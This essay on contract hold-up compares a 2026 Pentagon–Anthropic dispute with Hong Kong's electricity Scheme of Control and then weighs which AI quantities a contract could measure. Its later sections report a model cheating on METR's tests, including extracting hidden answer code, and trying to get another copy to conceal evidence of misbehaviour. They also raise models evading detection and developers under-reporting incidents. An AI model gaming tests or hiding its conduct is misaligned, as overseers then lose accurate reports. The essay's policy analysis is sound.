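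Levy and Spiller compared telephone companies in several countries to find out when companies invest despite this danger. They found sustained private investment only where the regulatory system limited what regulators could do, the political and legal system made those limits hard to change, and institutions such as courts enforced both. Countries that lacked these conditions did better with a licence, which offers stronger commitment but less flexibility. Countries with the weakest institutions might have to own the company themselves. Crocker and Masten count the United States among the countries where a commission can offer both flexibility and commitment.

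### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government, which tests Anthropic's models, also tried to change its terms for using them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either use. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

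On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to defence, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

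The Pentagon could have ended its dealings with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out. Anthropic would then have lost at most what remained of the $200 million. But the company presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's leverage came mostly from powers outside the agreement, which no clause in it could have limited.

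The Pentagon's supporters see the supplier as the one attempting hold-up. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had suggested that the department call it in real time to ask for exceptions. If that was the offer, a commander might have needed a company's consent during an operation, when switching supplier is impossible. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic had also offered an orderly exit, whereas a supplier trying to exploit a customer's dependence would make it hard to leave.

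### How the litigation stands

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin heard the challenge to the designation made under a 2010 defence procurement law. She issued a preliminary injunction in late March, and in her final ruling on 27 August she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the law. The next day, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

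The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that this law does not require a bad motive. The majority wrote that because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain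 risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and it was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

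By Levy and Spiller's standard, the company had real but incomplete protection. Courts heard Anthropic quickly, and one of them ruled against the president, but officials who lost under one law achieved much of what they wanted under another. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural failings as harmless and turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any contractor. If the ruling stands, other suppliers have reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Legal limits on what officials can promise add to the difficulty.

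### What gives a developer bargaining power

Less of a frontier developer's investment depends on any one government than a power company's does. The developer can use its data centres for other customers, and although it cannot recover the cost of training a model, it can sell the same model around the world. Some of its spending is more specific to one government. Anthropic built dedicated models for national security users and went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, which is worth little to a commercial customer. But a government that can block a model's release to everyone threatens the revenue meant to pay for its training. How vulnerable the developer is therefore depends on how much of its market the government can block.

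Moving abroad would offer a developer limited protection. It can copy a model's files to another country far more easily than a utility can move a power station, but it would still need data centres and skilled staff there, and access to the customers it left behind. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that two developers' chief executives have suggested using that access to enforce safety rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling in the market, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum to use access to models and markets as leverage. A threat to leave should work better against a small country, whose customers bring in little of the developer's revenue.

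Developers know more than governments about how they trained their models, but this gives them less control than the Pentagon claimed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, but tests may miss a hidden flaw. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing in Washington. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models.

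A deployed model also goes out of date. Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, so a customer that wants to keep up depends on the company for the next model. If a developer can decline to supply its next model, it can put pressure on a government without a secret switch.

Rivals limit that pressure. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. If every frontier developer had insisted on the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have had no supplier to switch to. Minimum restrictions shared by all developers can therefore protect a developer as well as the public, provided that no competitor drops them.

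But the Pentagon's alternatives could not fully replace Claude. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", and his department allowed 180 days to remove it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Michael wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. A frontier developer can recover bargaining power with each new model as long as it stays ahead of its competitors, whereas Vernon's mining company had nothing new to offer once it had dug the mine.

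### The summer restrictions

The government also has leverage when a model is finished but not yet on sale. In June 2026 the administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Axios describes it as improvised regulation that officials felt forced into by fears of cyberattacks. Yet Trump's executive order of the same month expressly did not create a power to require licences.

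A developer might comply with the request, even if it has no legal force, to avoid a costly delay. Suppose a finished model would earn 10 a month, after running costs, for the year before a rival overtakes it. If the government holds the model back for three months, the developer loses 30, so it would accept any condition that costs less than 30 to avoid the delay. The loss is smaller if the government delays the rival's model too, so treating competitors alike would weaken this pressure.

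These restrictions were not necessarily hold-up. Officials who learn that a model can break into important computer systems have a good reason to ask for new terms. Hold-up would mean using the delay to obtain something unrelated to that danger, and neither ARI nor Axios reports such a demand. But outsiders cannot easily tell hold-up from a justified request when the government acts without published criteria. ARI wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model, and penalties that do not depend on "political whims". These rules would restrain officials in the way Levy and Spiller recommend and still let them stop a dangerous release.

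### Which side is likelier to hold up the other

The US government is currently more likely to use its leverage to demand new terms from a developer after signing than the reverse. It can close a large part of the developer's market and use laws unrelated to their agreement. Its position is strongest when the developer has a finished model waiting for release, rivals are ready to supply the same service, and the courts are slow or tend to defer to the government. The danger is greatest when the agency buying from the developer and the agency overseeing it answer to the same president, because a contract dispute can then affect safety decisions.

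A developer gains the upper hand when its model is clearly better than any rival's and an agency has built its work around that model. This is more likely in a country that has no frontier developer of its own and no legal power to compel a foreign one. The agency can depend less on the developer by keeping a second supplier ready, which makes switching easier.

In an agreement that covers only testing, the developer has the advantage because it controls access to its unreleased models and can leave without penalty. It can refuse inconvenient terms unless the government threatens to use some other power against it. Such a threat may keep the developer in the agreement, but a developer that expects officials to use the test results against it in an unrelated dispute has a reason to show the testers less.

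## Negotiated agreements with a fixed formula

A government and a company can reduce the risk of hold-up by agreeing in advance on a formula for what each of them gets. Hong Kong has regulated electricity this way since 1964, through contracts called Scheme of Control Agreements. The current contracts are with CLP and the smaller HK Electric, two investor-owned companies that have their own power stations and wires, and expire at the end of 2033. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Scheme of Control Agreements*, the contracts are not franchises and give neither company an exclusive right to supply electricity, although these two have always been the only suppliers.

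### What CLP owes and what it may earn

In the Hong Kong Government's *Scheme of Control Agreement* (2017), CLP and its generating company accept a "continuing obligation" to provide enough facilities to meet demand throughout the term. In exchange, the government accepts that shareholders should earn a reasonable return, given their risk and invested capital. This arrangement has hardly changed since the 1964 *Scheme of Control* from China Light & Power, as CLP was then called. The agreement puts the duty to supply in its introductory statements and ties penalties to measured performance rather than to that duty.

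Each year the companies may earn 8% of their average net fixed assets. Net fixed assets are what they have spent on land, buildings, plant and equipment, less depreciation, and the average is of the balances at the start and end of the year. A company with average assets of HK$100 billion may earn HK$8 billion a year, compared with HK$9.99 billion at the previous contract's rate of 9.99%. CLP's actual assets are close to that amount. In a paper for legislators, *New Scheme of Control Agreements with the Two Power Companies* (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 2017), the government estimated that the lower rate would cost CLP HK$2.1 billion a year, which implies assets of about HK$106 billion.

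The permitted return has to pay lenders as well as shareholders. If the company has borrowed HK$40 billion of its HK$100 billion at 4%, interest takes HK$1.6 billion of the HK$8 billion return. That leaves HK$6.4 billion for shareholders who put in HK$60 billion, a return of 10.7%. A company that borrows at less than 8% therefore earns more than 8% on its shareholders' money.

### How the price follows from the return

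About every five years, CLP submits a development plan with its forecasts of demand, spending and prices. The Executive Council, which advises Hong Kong's chief executive, has to approve it. Each October the government and CLP then review the basic tariff, the price before fuel adjustments, for the coming year. If the plan forecast a basic tariff of 100 cents per kilowatt-hour, CLP can charge up to 105 cents without returning to the council. It needs the council's approval to charge more than that, up to 110.25 cents, and a higher price requires a review of the whole plan.

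If the two sides disagree, CLP can still charge up to 105 cents in the meantime. This interim rule is important because arbitrators can settle most disputes under the contract, but not disputes about the basic tariff. It favours the company and prevents officials from freezing the price by refusing to agree, which is the kind of hold-up that investors in power stations fear.

Actual revenue never matches the forecast, so CLP keeps a Tariff Stabilisation Fund. If operating costs and taxes come to HK$42 billion and the permitted return is HK$8 billion, CLP needs HK$50 billion from customers. If they pay HK$51 billion, the extra HK$1 billion goes into the fund. If they pay HK$49 billion, CLP takes HK$1 billion out, but it cannot take more than the fund contains. With only HK$0.4 billion in the fund, CLP would earn HK$0.6 billion less than the formula permits. CLP records the fund as a liability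 and pays interest on it out of its own return. When the projected balance exceeds 5% of annual sales revenue, CLP must return the excess the following year through a rebate or a lower tariff.

CLP handles fuel separately. Fuel cost the company HK$19.7 billion in 2024, or 39% of its revenue, according to CLP's *Scheme of Control Statement* (2025). CLP agrees a standard fuel cost with the government and passes any difference from the actual cost on to customers, as often as monthly. This protects the company from swings in world prices, but its shareholders gain nothing under the formula when it buys fuel cheaply. The government's main check is an annual audit that includes fuel purchasing.

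### Rewards and penalties

The contract adjusts the return for four measures of service. The percentages in the table are shares of average net fixed assets.

| Measure | Largest reward | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the year in which the average customer has power | 0.015% at 99.996% or more | 0.015% at 99.992% or less |
| New supplies connected on the day the wiring passes inspection | 0.01% at 100% | 0.01% at 99.98% or less |
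| Inspection appointments that CLP keeps on time | 0.01% at 99.8% or more | 0.01% at 97.9% or less |
| Average time to restore supply after a grid fault | 0.015% at 65 minutes or less | 0.015% above 85 minutes |

Availability of 99.996% means about 21 minutes without power in a year, and 99.992% means about 42. The targets are demanding, but the penalties are small. A company with HK$100 billion of assets that failed as badly as possible on all four targets would lose HK$50 million, or 0.6% of its permitted return.

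The measurements determine the penalties, but officials help decide what the measurements include. For example, a planned interruption does not count if its purpose is to improve the network and the government considers it fair and reasonable.

### Why the company gains by building

At 8%, a further HK$10 billion of assets adds HK$800 million a year to the permitted return. In 1962, the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company whose permitted return is higher than its cost of capital will use more capital than it needs to supply its customers at the lowest cost. The size of this incentive, known as the Averch–Johnson effect, depends on the gap between the two rates. The company gains HK$100 million a year by building if investors would fund the HK$10 billion at 7%, but gains nothing if they demand 8%.

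The gap was probably largest before 2008, when the companies earned 13.5% to 15%. The government estimated a suitable range, based on the cost of capital, at 7% to 11%. For the 2017 contract, a consultant recommended 7% to 9%. If the consultant was right, a rate of 8% should give the companies much less reason to overbuild.

Depreciation gives them a further reason to keep investing. Under the contract, the company writes off a generating plant evenly over 25 years, so its return on the plant shrinks every year. Over its life, a HK$10 billion plant brings in HK$10 billion of depreciation and another HK$10 billion of permitted return. The company then needs a new plant to keep its profits up. The same incentive can apply to small purchases. Hong Kong also used a formula of this kind for buses, and China Motor Bus' *Scheme of Control Statement* (1989) counted spare parts among the assets that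 earned 15%, so the company could make money on a gearbox stored in a warehouse.

Hong Kong relies on two main safeguards. The Executive Council can refuse to approve a development plan, and the company loses part of its return if new generating capacity exceeds what demand requires. Since the 2017 contracts took effect, the companies have had to exclude the full value of surplus machinery from their assets until demand catches up, rather than half as before. The deduction has usually been small. HK Electric's *Ten-Year Scheme of Control Statement* records HK$24 million in 2015 and HK$21 million in 2016, the latter about 0.4% of its permitted return. HK Electric made no deduction in 2018 or 2019. The accounts do not show whether the company built little surplus capacity or built more that the test failed to detect.

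The government also pays the companies to help customers use less electricity. The rewards for energy audits, building improvements and the resulting savings can reach 0.26% of CLP's assets a year, but 65% of this money goes to a community fund, according to CLP's *Overview of the Scheme of Control Agreement (SCA) for 2018-2033*. With HK$100 billion of assets, CLP could keep HK$91 million a year. It would earn as much by adding HK$1.1 billion of assets.

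A British-style price cap gives a company different incentives. The regulator lets the price rise each year by inflation minus X, where X is the improvement in efficiency it expects. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, a price of 100 cents becomes

100 × (1 + 0.03 − 0.02) = 101 cents,

whatever the company spends. If it cuts its costs by 5 cents per unit, it keeps the 5 cents until the regulator next resets the price. In Hong Kong the same saving goes to customers, because the return depends on assets alone. A company under a cap also gains nothing from an unnecessary power station before the next reset, though it may be tempted to put off necessary repairs. Someone must also choose X and the starting price, so a price cap needs periodic decisions that Hong Kong's formula largely avoids.

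### Sixty years of renegotiation

The first agreement came out of a threat of nationalisation, which a commission had recommended for both of Hong Kong's power companies in January 1960. In June 1964 Duncan Sandys, the British minister responsible, told Parliament that the government would instead legislate to control the companies' tariffs and dividends, and grant them certain rights in return (Hansard, 1964). Meanwhile CLP wanted to form a generating company with the oil company Esso. The Executive Council had no objection in principle, provided the companies accepted some form of control.

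The companies offered to accept control in any form, "statutory or otherwise", and to meet public demand in full, according to a memorandum in the British Foreign Office file *Supplies of electricity for Hong Kong* (1977). The government announced its approval of the project on 23 November 1964, according to Hong Kong Government Information Services' *Daily Information Bulletin* (1964). Britain then withdrew the threat of nationalisation, according to the South China Morning Post. The government's position was strong, like that of US officials in 2026 with unreleased AI models, because the company needed approval for a valuable project and its alternative was worse.

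The formula suited the circumstances of 1964, because a return on assets is easier to defend when a city urgently needs power stations than when it mostly has enough. The Hong Kong Government's *Control of Electricity Undertakings* (1964) put the growth in demand at 20% a year. CLP needed HK$427 million over five years beyond what depreciation would provide, and it objected on principle to borrowing. Officials therefore proposed to let it collect HK$107 million of this from customers as extra profit, with restrictions on how it used the money. The present stabilisation fund descends from that arrangement.

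CLP and the government signed new agreements in 1978, 1992, 2008 and 2017. The 1992 agreement stayed in force through Hong Kong's transfer from Britain to China in 1997. CLP's terms have steadily tightened since.

| | 1993–2008 | 2008–2018 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted return | 13.5%, or 15% on assets that shareholders financed | 9.99%, or 11% on renewable energy | 8% |
| Length | 15 years | 10 years, with a government option for 5 more | 15 years and 3 months |
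| Surplus machinery that earns no return | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Limit on the stabilisation fund | 12.5% of annual sales, from 2004 | 8%, later 5% | 5% |

The government consulted the public in 2005 and 2006 before negotiating the 2008 terms. Respondents supported a lower return and a shorter contract. The companies wanted to keep 13.5% to 15%, while officials had repeatedly promised in public that the return would be in single digits. They agreed on 9.99%, the highest single-digit rate to two decimal places. According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *New Scheme of Control Agreements With the Two Power Companies* (2008), this cut the companies' combined earnings by around HK$5 billion a year. But the government also promised that the companies could earn the same rate until 2023, even if it replaced the system in 2018.

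That promise shaped the next negotiation. Officials consulted again from March to June 2015 and received more than 15,000 submissions. More than half supported keeping the return at 9.99%, and most respondents who addressed the contract's length favoured keeping ten years with an option for five more. The companies insisted they could earn 9.99% until 2023. The final contracts cut the rate to 8% as soon as they took effect, but ran for 15 years.

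The companies seem to have accepted the lower rate five years early in exchange for ten more years of the formula after 2023. At 2016 asset values, CLP gave up about HK$10.5 billion by doing so, and HK Electric about HK$5 billion. The government justified the longer term by saying it wanted the companies to replace coal plants with gas units, which run for 30 years or more. Both the rate and the length differed from what most respondents to the consultation had supported, so the consultation was only advisory.

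Changes between these negotiations have been smaller. A draft *Scheme of Control* (1977) already allowed each side to ask for new terms partway through, but left the old ones in force until everyone agreed. The present contract works the same way, with requests allowed in 2023 and 2028. *New power co. provisions set for January 1* (2003) reports that the government obtained the first limit on the surplus fund in a 2003 review, after long-standing complaints that CLP was hoarding customers' money. In 2013 the government asked for a lower return and the companies refused, but it did get a lower limit on the fund and stricter service targets. The Hong Kong Government's *2013 Mid-term Review of Scheme of Control Agreements completed* (2013) called this the best package it could achieve.

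The 2023 review produced two additions but left the return at 8%. The Hong Kong Government's *Supplemental Agreement* (2023) requires CLP to contribute up to HK$180 million to help households that use little electricity if an energy crisis raises the total tariff by more than 10% within a year. The Hong Kong Government's *Supplemental Agreement* (2024) with HK Electric sets the trigger at 20% and limits the company's contribution to the performance rewards it has earned that year. Neither agreement gives a reason for the different triggers.

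The other addition is a penalty for large power cuts, based on the total number of minutes that customers were without power. If 10,000 customers lose power for 15 hours, 20,000 for 10 hours and 30,000 for 5 hours, the total is 30 million customer-minutes. The penalty is then 0.03% of CLP's assets, or HK$30 million on assets of HK$100 billion. Power cuts caused by severe weather or a third party do not count.

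### Is a fixed formula worth its price?

The main argument for the formula is predictability. A company building a plant to last decades knows how the government will calculate its return for up to 15 years, and officials cannot cut the rate when prices become unpopular. This protection worked in the 2013 review, when the government openly wanted a lower return but could not impose one. Most respondents in 2015 thought the contracts were effective and the electricity supply reliable. The arrangement has also done well by the standard of durability used for other agreements, because companies have kept supplying the city while the parties have added duties and tightened penalties.

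Customers have paid for that predictability. In 2013 a consultant suggested a return of 6% to 8%, but the companies kept 9.99% until the contracts expired in 2018. At 2016 asset values, the difference between 9.99% and 8% over those five years was about HK$15 billion. The Consumer Council, Hong Kong's consumer watchdog, objected that the companies earned a high return without risk. The companies do bear some risk, since the fund can run out and surplus machinery earns nothing. But they bear little of the fuel risk and can seek a higher tariff after a bad year, so a return suited to a riskier business is hard to justify.

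Supporters also argue that a formula leaves officials no discretion to abuse, which is true of the rate but much less true of the assets. The Executive Council decides which investments to approve. If a company has assets of HK$100 billion and earns 8% on them, approving another HK$10 billion of investment raises its return by as much as increasing the rate to 8.8%. Critics of overinvestment have therefore looked beyond the rate. Tso (2013), in *Responses to Scheme of Control Agreements with the two Power Companies*, told legislators that the first priority was to contain the growth in fixed assets. CLP (2013) defended the framework to them as a way to support the city's long-term development. A government that uses a formula still needs engineers and accountants who can judge whether a proposed power station is necessary or would only add to the company's profit.

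The closed negotiations are harder to defend. Legislators learned of the 2008 and 2017 terms on the day the government signed them, when it was too late to change anything. Arbitration is confidential, and the government and the company must agree on what they publish to explain each tariff change. But the government publishes the contracts in full, including the formulas, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Publicity can also restrain a company more than its contract does. While the 9.99% return was in force, public protest led CLP to cut a proposed 9.2% price rise almost in half, the South China Morning Post reported.

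The most serious weakness is that the government can change important terms only with the company's consent or when the contract expires. The government used expiry to win large cuts in the rate of return in 2008 and 2018, but it has to live with the old terms until then. A promise made to secure one agreement can also weaken its position in the next negotiation, as the guarantee until 2023 did. The company also has protection after expiry. If the government opens the market to competitors after 2033 and leaves CLP with plants that can no longer recover their costs, CLP can recover the unavoidable loss from the market, and arbitrators will set the amount if the two sides disagree. This clause does not cover a lower rate of return in the next contract.

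If the parties reached 2033 without a new agreement, CLP would still own its power stations and wires, but no agreement would limit its profits. The government would probably have to legislate quickly or accept an extension on the company's terms. A government that signs a fixed-formula contract should prepare a statute well before the contract ends, even if it hopes not to need one.

Five years between reviews is workable in Hong Kong because power stations change slowly and both sides can audit their costs. A frontier AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so an AI contract of this kind would need a much shorter term and would have to be based on a quantity that both sides could still measure when the term ended.

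## What can be measured in an AI developer's agreement

Hong Kong's formula depends on asset value, which accountants can check. An auditor who goes through CLP's invoices and depreciation schedules should arrive at nearly the same figure as CLP did, so neither side gains much by disputing it. Most of the numbers that describe an AI model are harder to determine than the value of a power station.

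A quantity must pass four tests before a formula can safely use it. Both sides must be able to observe it while the contract is running. A third party, such as an arbitrator, must be able to verify it. The company must not be able to change it easily without changing what the government cares about. It must also mean much the same at the end of the term as at the start.

Observing something is easier than verifying it. A developer and a tester working in its offices may both know that a model misleads its users, but if neither can prove this to an arbitrator, no one can enforce a duty that depends on it.

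### Capability scores

The most direct trigger for stricter duties would be what a model can do. METR (2026) measures this for software work with a "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

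In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If a contract gave testers an extra 30 days with any model whose time horizon exceeded 16 hours, whether they got those days would depend on how METR scored the cheating.

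| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Extra 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The parties could write METR's usual rule into the contract, but 16 hours is well inside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, so the duty would depend on a difference that the test cannot reliably detect. Someone would also still have to decide which attempts were cheating. Under the usual rule, a model scores lower the more it cheats, so a developer that failed to train its model not to cheat could end up with lighter duties.

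METR still reached the useful conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was an expert judgement, which no formula would have produced from the three figures in the table.

The set-up of a test can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. Software called a harness connects the model to the games and controls what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.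 A clause in an agreement that took effect at a score of 90% would apply at every reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter, but at none with the Standard harness.

Both scores are valid. The Standard harness compares all companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests each model with features its developer designed for it. A safety agreement should probably use the Provider Adapter score, because customers will have those features too. But using it gives the developer some control over the test, and ARC Prize cannot read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

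The harness affects other models' scores too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Journalists have confused the two kinds of score. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with a Standard score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

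OpenAI used the higher figure on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*. If a score above 90% had brought extra duties, the company would have had a reason to argue for the lower figure.

Tests can also contain faults that people find only after relying on them. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 expert-screened programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test. Some problems rejected correct solutions for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

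The leading models that OpenAI examined could also reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. A model could hardly have scored 90% on this test without having seen some of the answers in training, so whether it triggered a clause set at that score would have depended on memory as much as skill.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Researchers working with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, while a team of engineers found 249. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which exceeds the share of sound tasks, so the models must have passed some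 of the broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A five-year agreement signed in August 2024 might well have named SWE-bench Verified. The test would have lost its value after 18 months, and the replacement OpenAI first recommended would have failed too.

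### Training compute

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is easier to verify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, points out that a company can estimate it before development. Outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing the company's secrets. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 20,000 chips that each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 90 days perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. Another way is to use the size of the model and the amount of training data.

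The European Commission's guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. At that accuracy, two honest estimates of a training run that used 9 × 10^24 operations could be 7 × 10^24 and 11 × 10^24, on opposite sides of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Outsiders without a company's records estimate training compute much less accurately. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes California's threshold of 10^26, and it labels the estimate speculative. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not necessarily track the exact amount of compute they use, so a contract that uses compute as a measure should require the developer to keep records and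 open them to an auditor.

A model trained with less compute can be more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's rough illustration, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training can now achieve with $20 million of pre-training what once took $200 million. A contract whose duties applied to any model trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4.5 would probably not have covered GPT-5.

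The answer also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI compared only the final training runs. If a contract also counted the experiments that led up to them, GPT-5's total would probably have been higher than GPT-4.5's. Epoch also asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data. The Commission has settled one such question by counting a larger model's compute when deciding whether a smaller model derived from it is "general-purpose", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

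Developers can also make a model more capable after training. Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training* that a model trained with 10^24 operations may, by reasoning for longer or trying many answers, match one trained with 10^26 that answers in a single pass. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a measure that combines training compute and the compute used to run the model, as a weighted sum of their logarithms. But the parties would have to agree on the weights, and customers use very different amounts of compute to run the same model.

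A fixed threshold, such as California's, also covers more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues would use compute to select only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review the number regularly. A contract could instead define its threshold by rank, but then the developer's duties would depend on figures that only its rivals have.

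Experts do not agree on the right level either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

### Incident counts

A government could instead charge a developer for each safety incident, as Hong Kong penalises its electricity companies for large power cuts. Customers notice a power cut whether or not the company reports it. But when a model deceives a researcher or gets round a restriction, often only the developer can find out, and only if it looks. The number of reported incidents therefore depends on how many the developer detects and how many of those it discloses.

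Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. One detects 60 and reports them all, while the other detects 20 and reports 10. At $1 million per reported incident, the more careful company pays $60 million and the other pays $10 million. The second company would save money by monitoring its models even less.

A low count of faults can even be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. Under a formula that rewarded a falling count, the same change would score as an improvement.

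An inspector could try to correct the count by staging incidents. If the developer's monitoring catches 80% of them, 40 reports of genuine incidents would suggest that about 50 occurred. But this works only if genuine incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones, which is doubtful for a model that hides its behaviour. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as one for each agent that took part. An agreement would do better to penalise concealment and late reporting than the incident itself.

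### Procedural quantities

The steps a developer takes to let others check its models are much easier to count. An arbitrator can use login records to see how long testers had access and company messages to see when staff learned of an incident. But a company can supply the agreed quantity of something worthless, so the contract has to define what counts.

| Quantity | How a company could comply on paper | Wording that would help |
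|---|---|---|
| Days of access before release | Give testers an old version, or only one that refuses dangerous requests | Count only days when testers can use the final version, with and without its safeguards |
| Hours to report an incident | Start the clock only when a manager "confirms" the incident | Start the clock at the first automatic alert or staff message |
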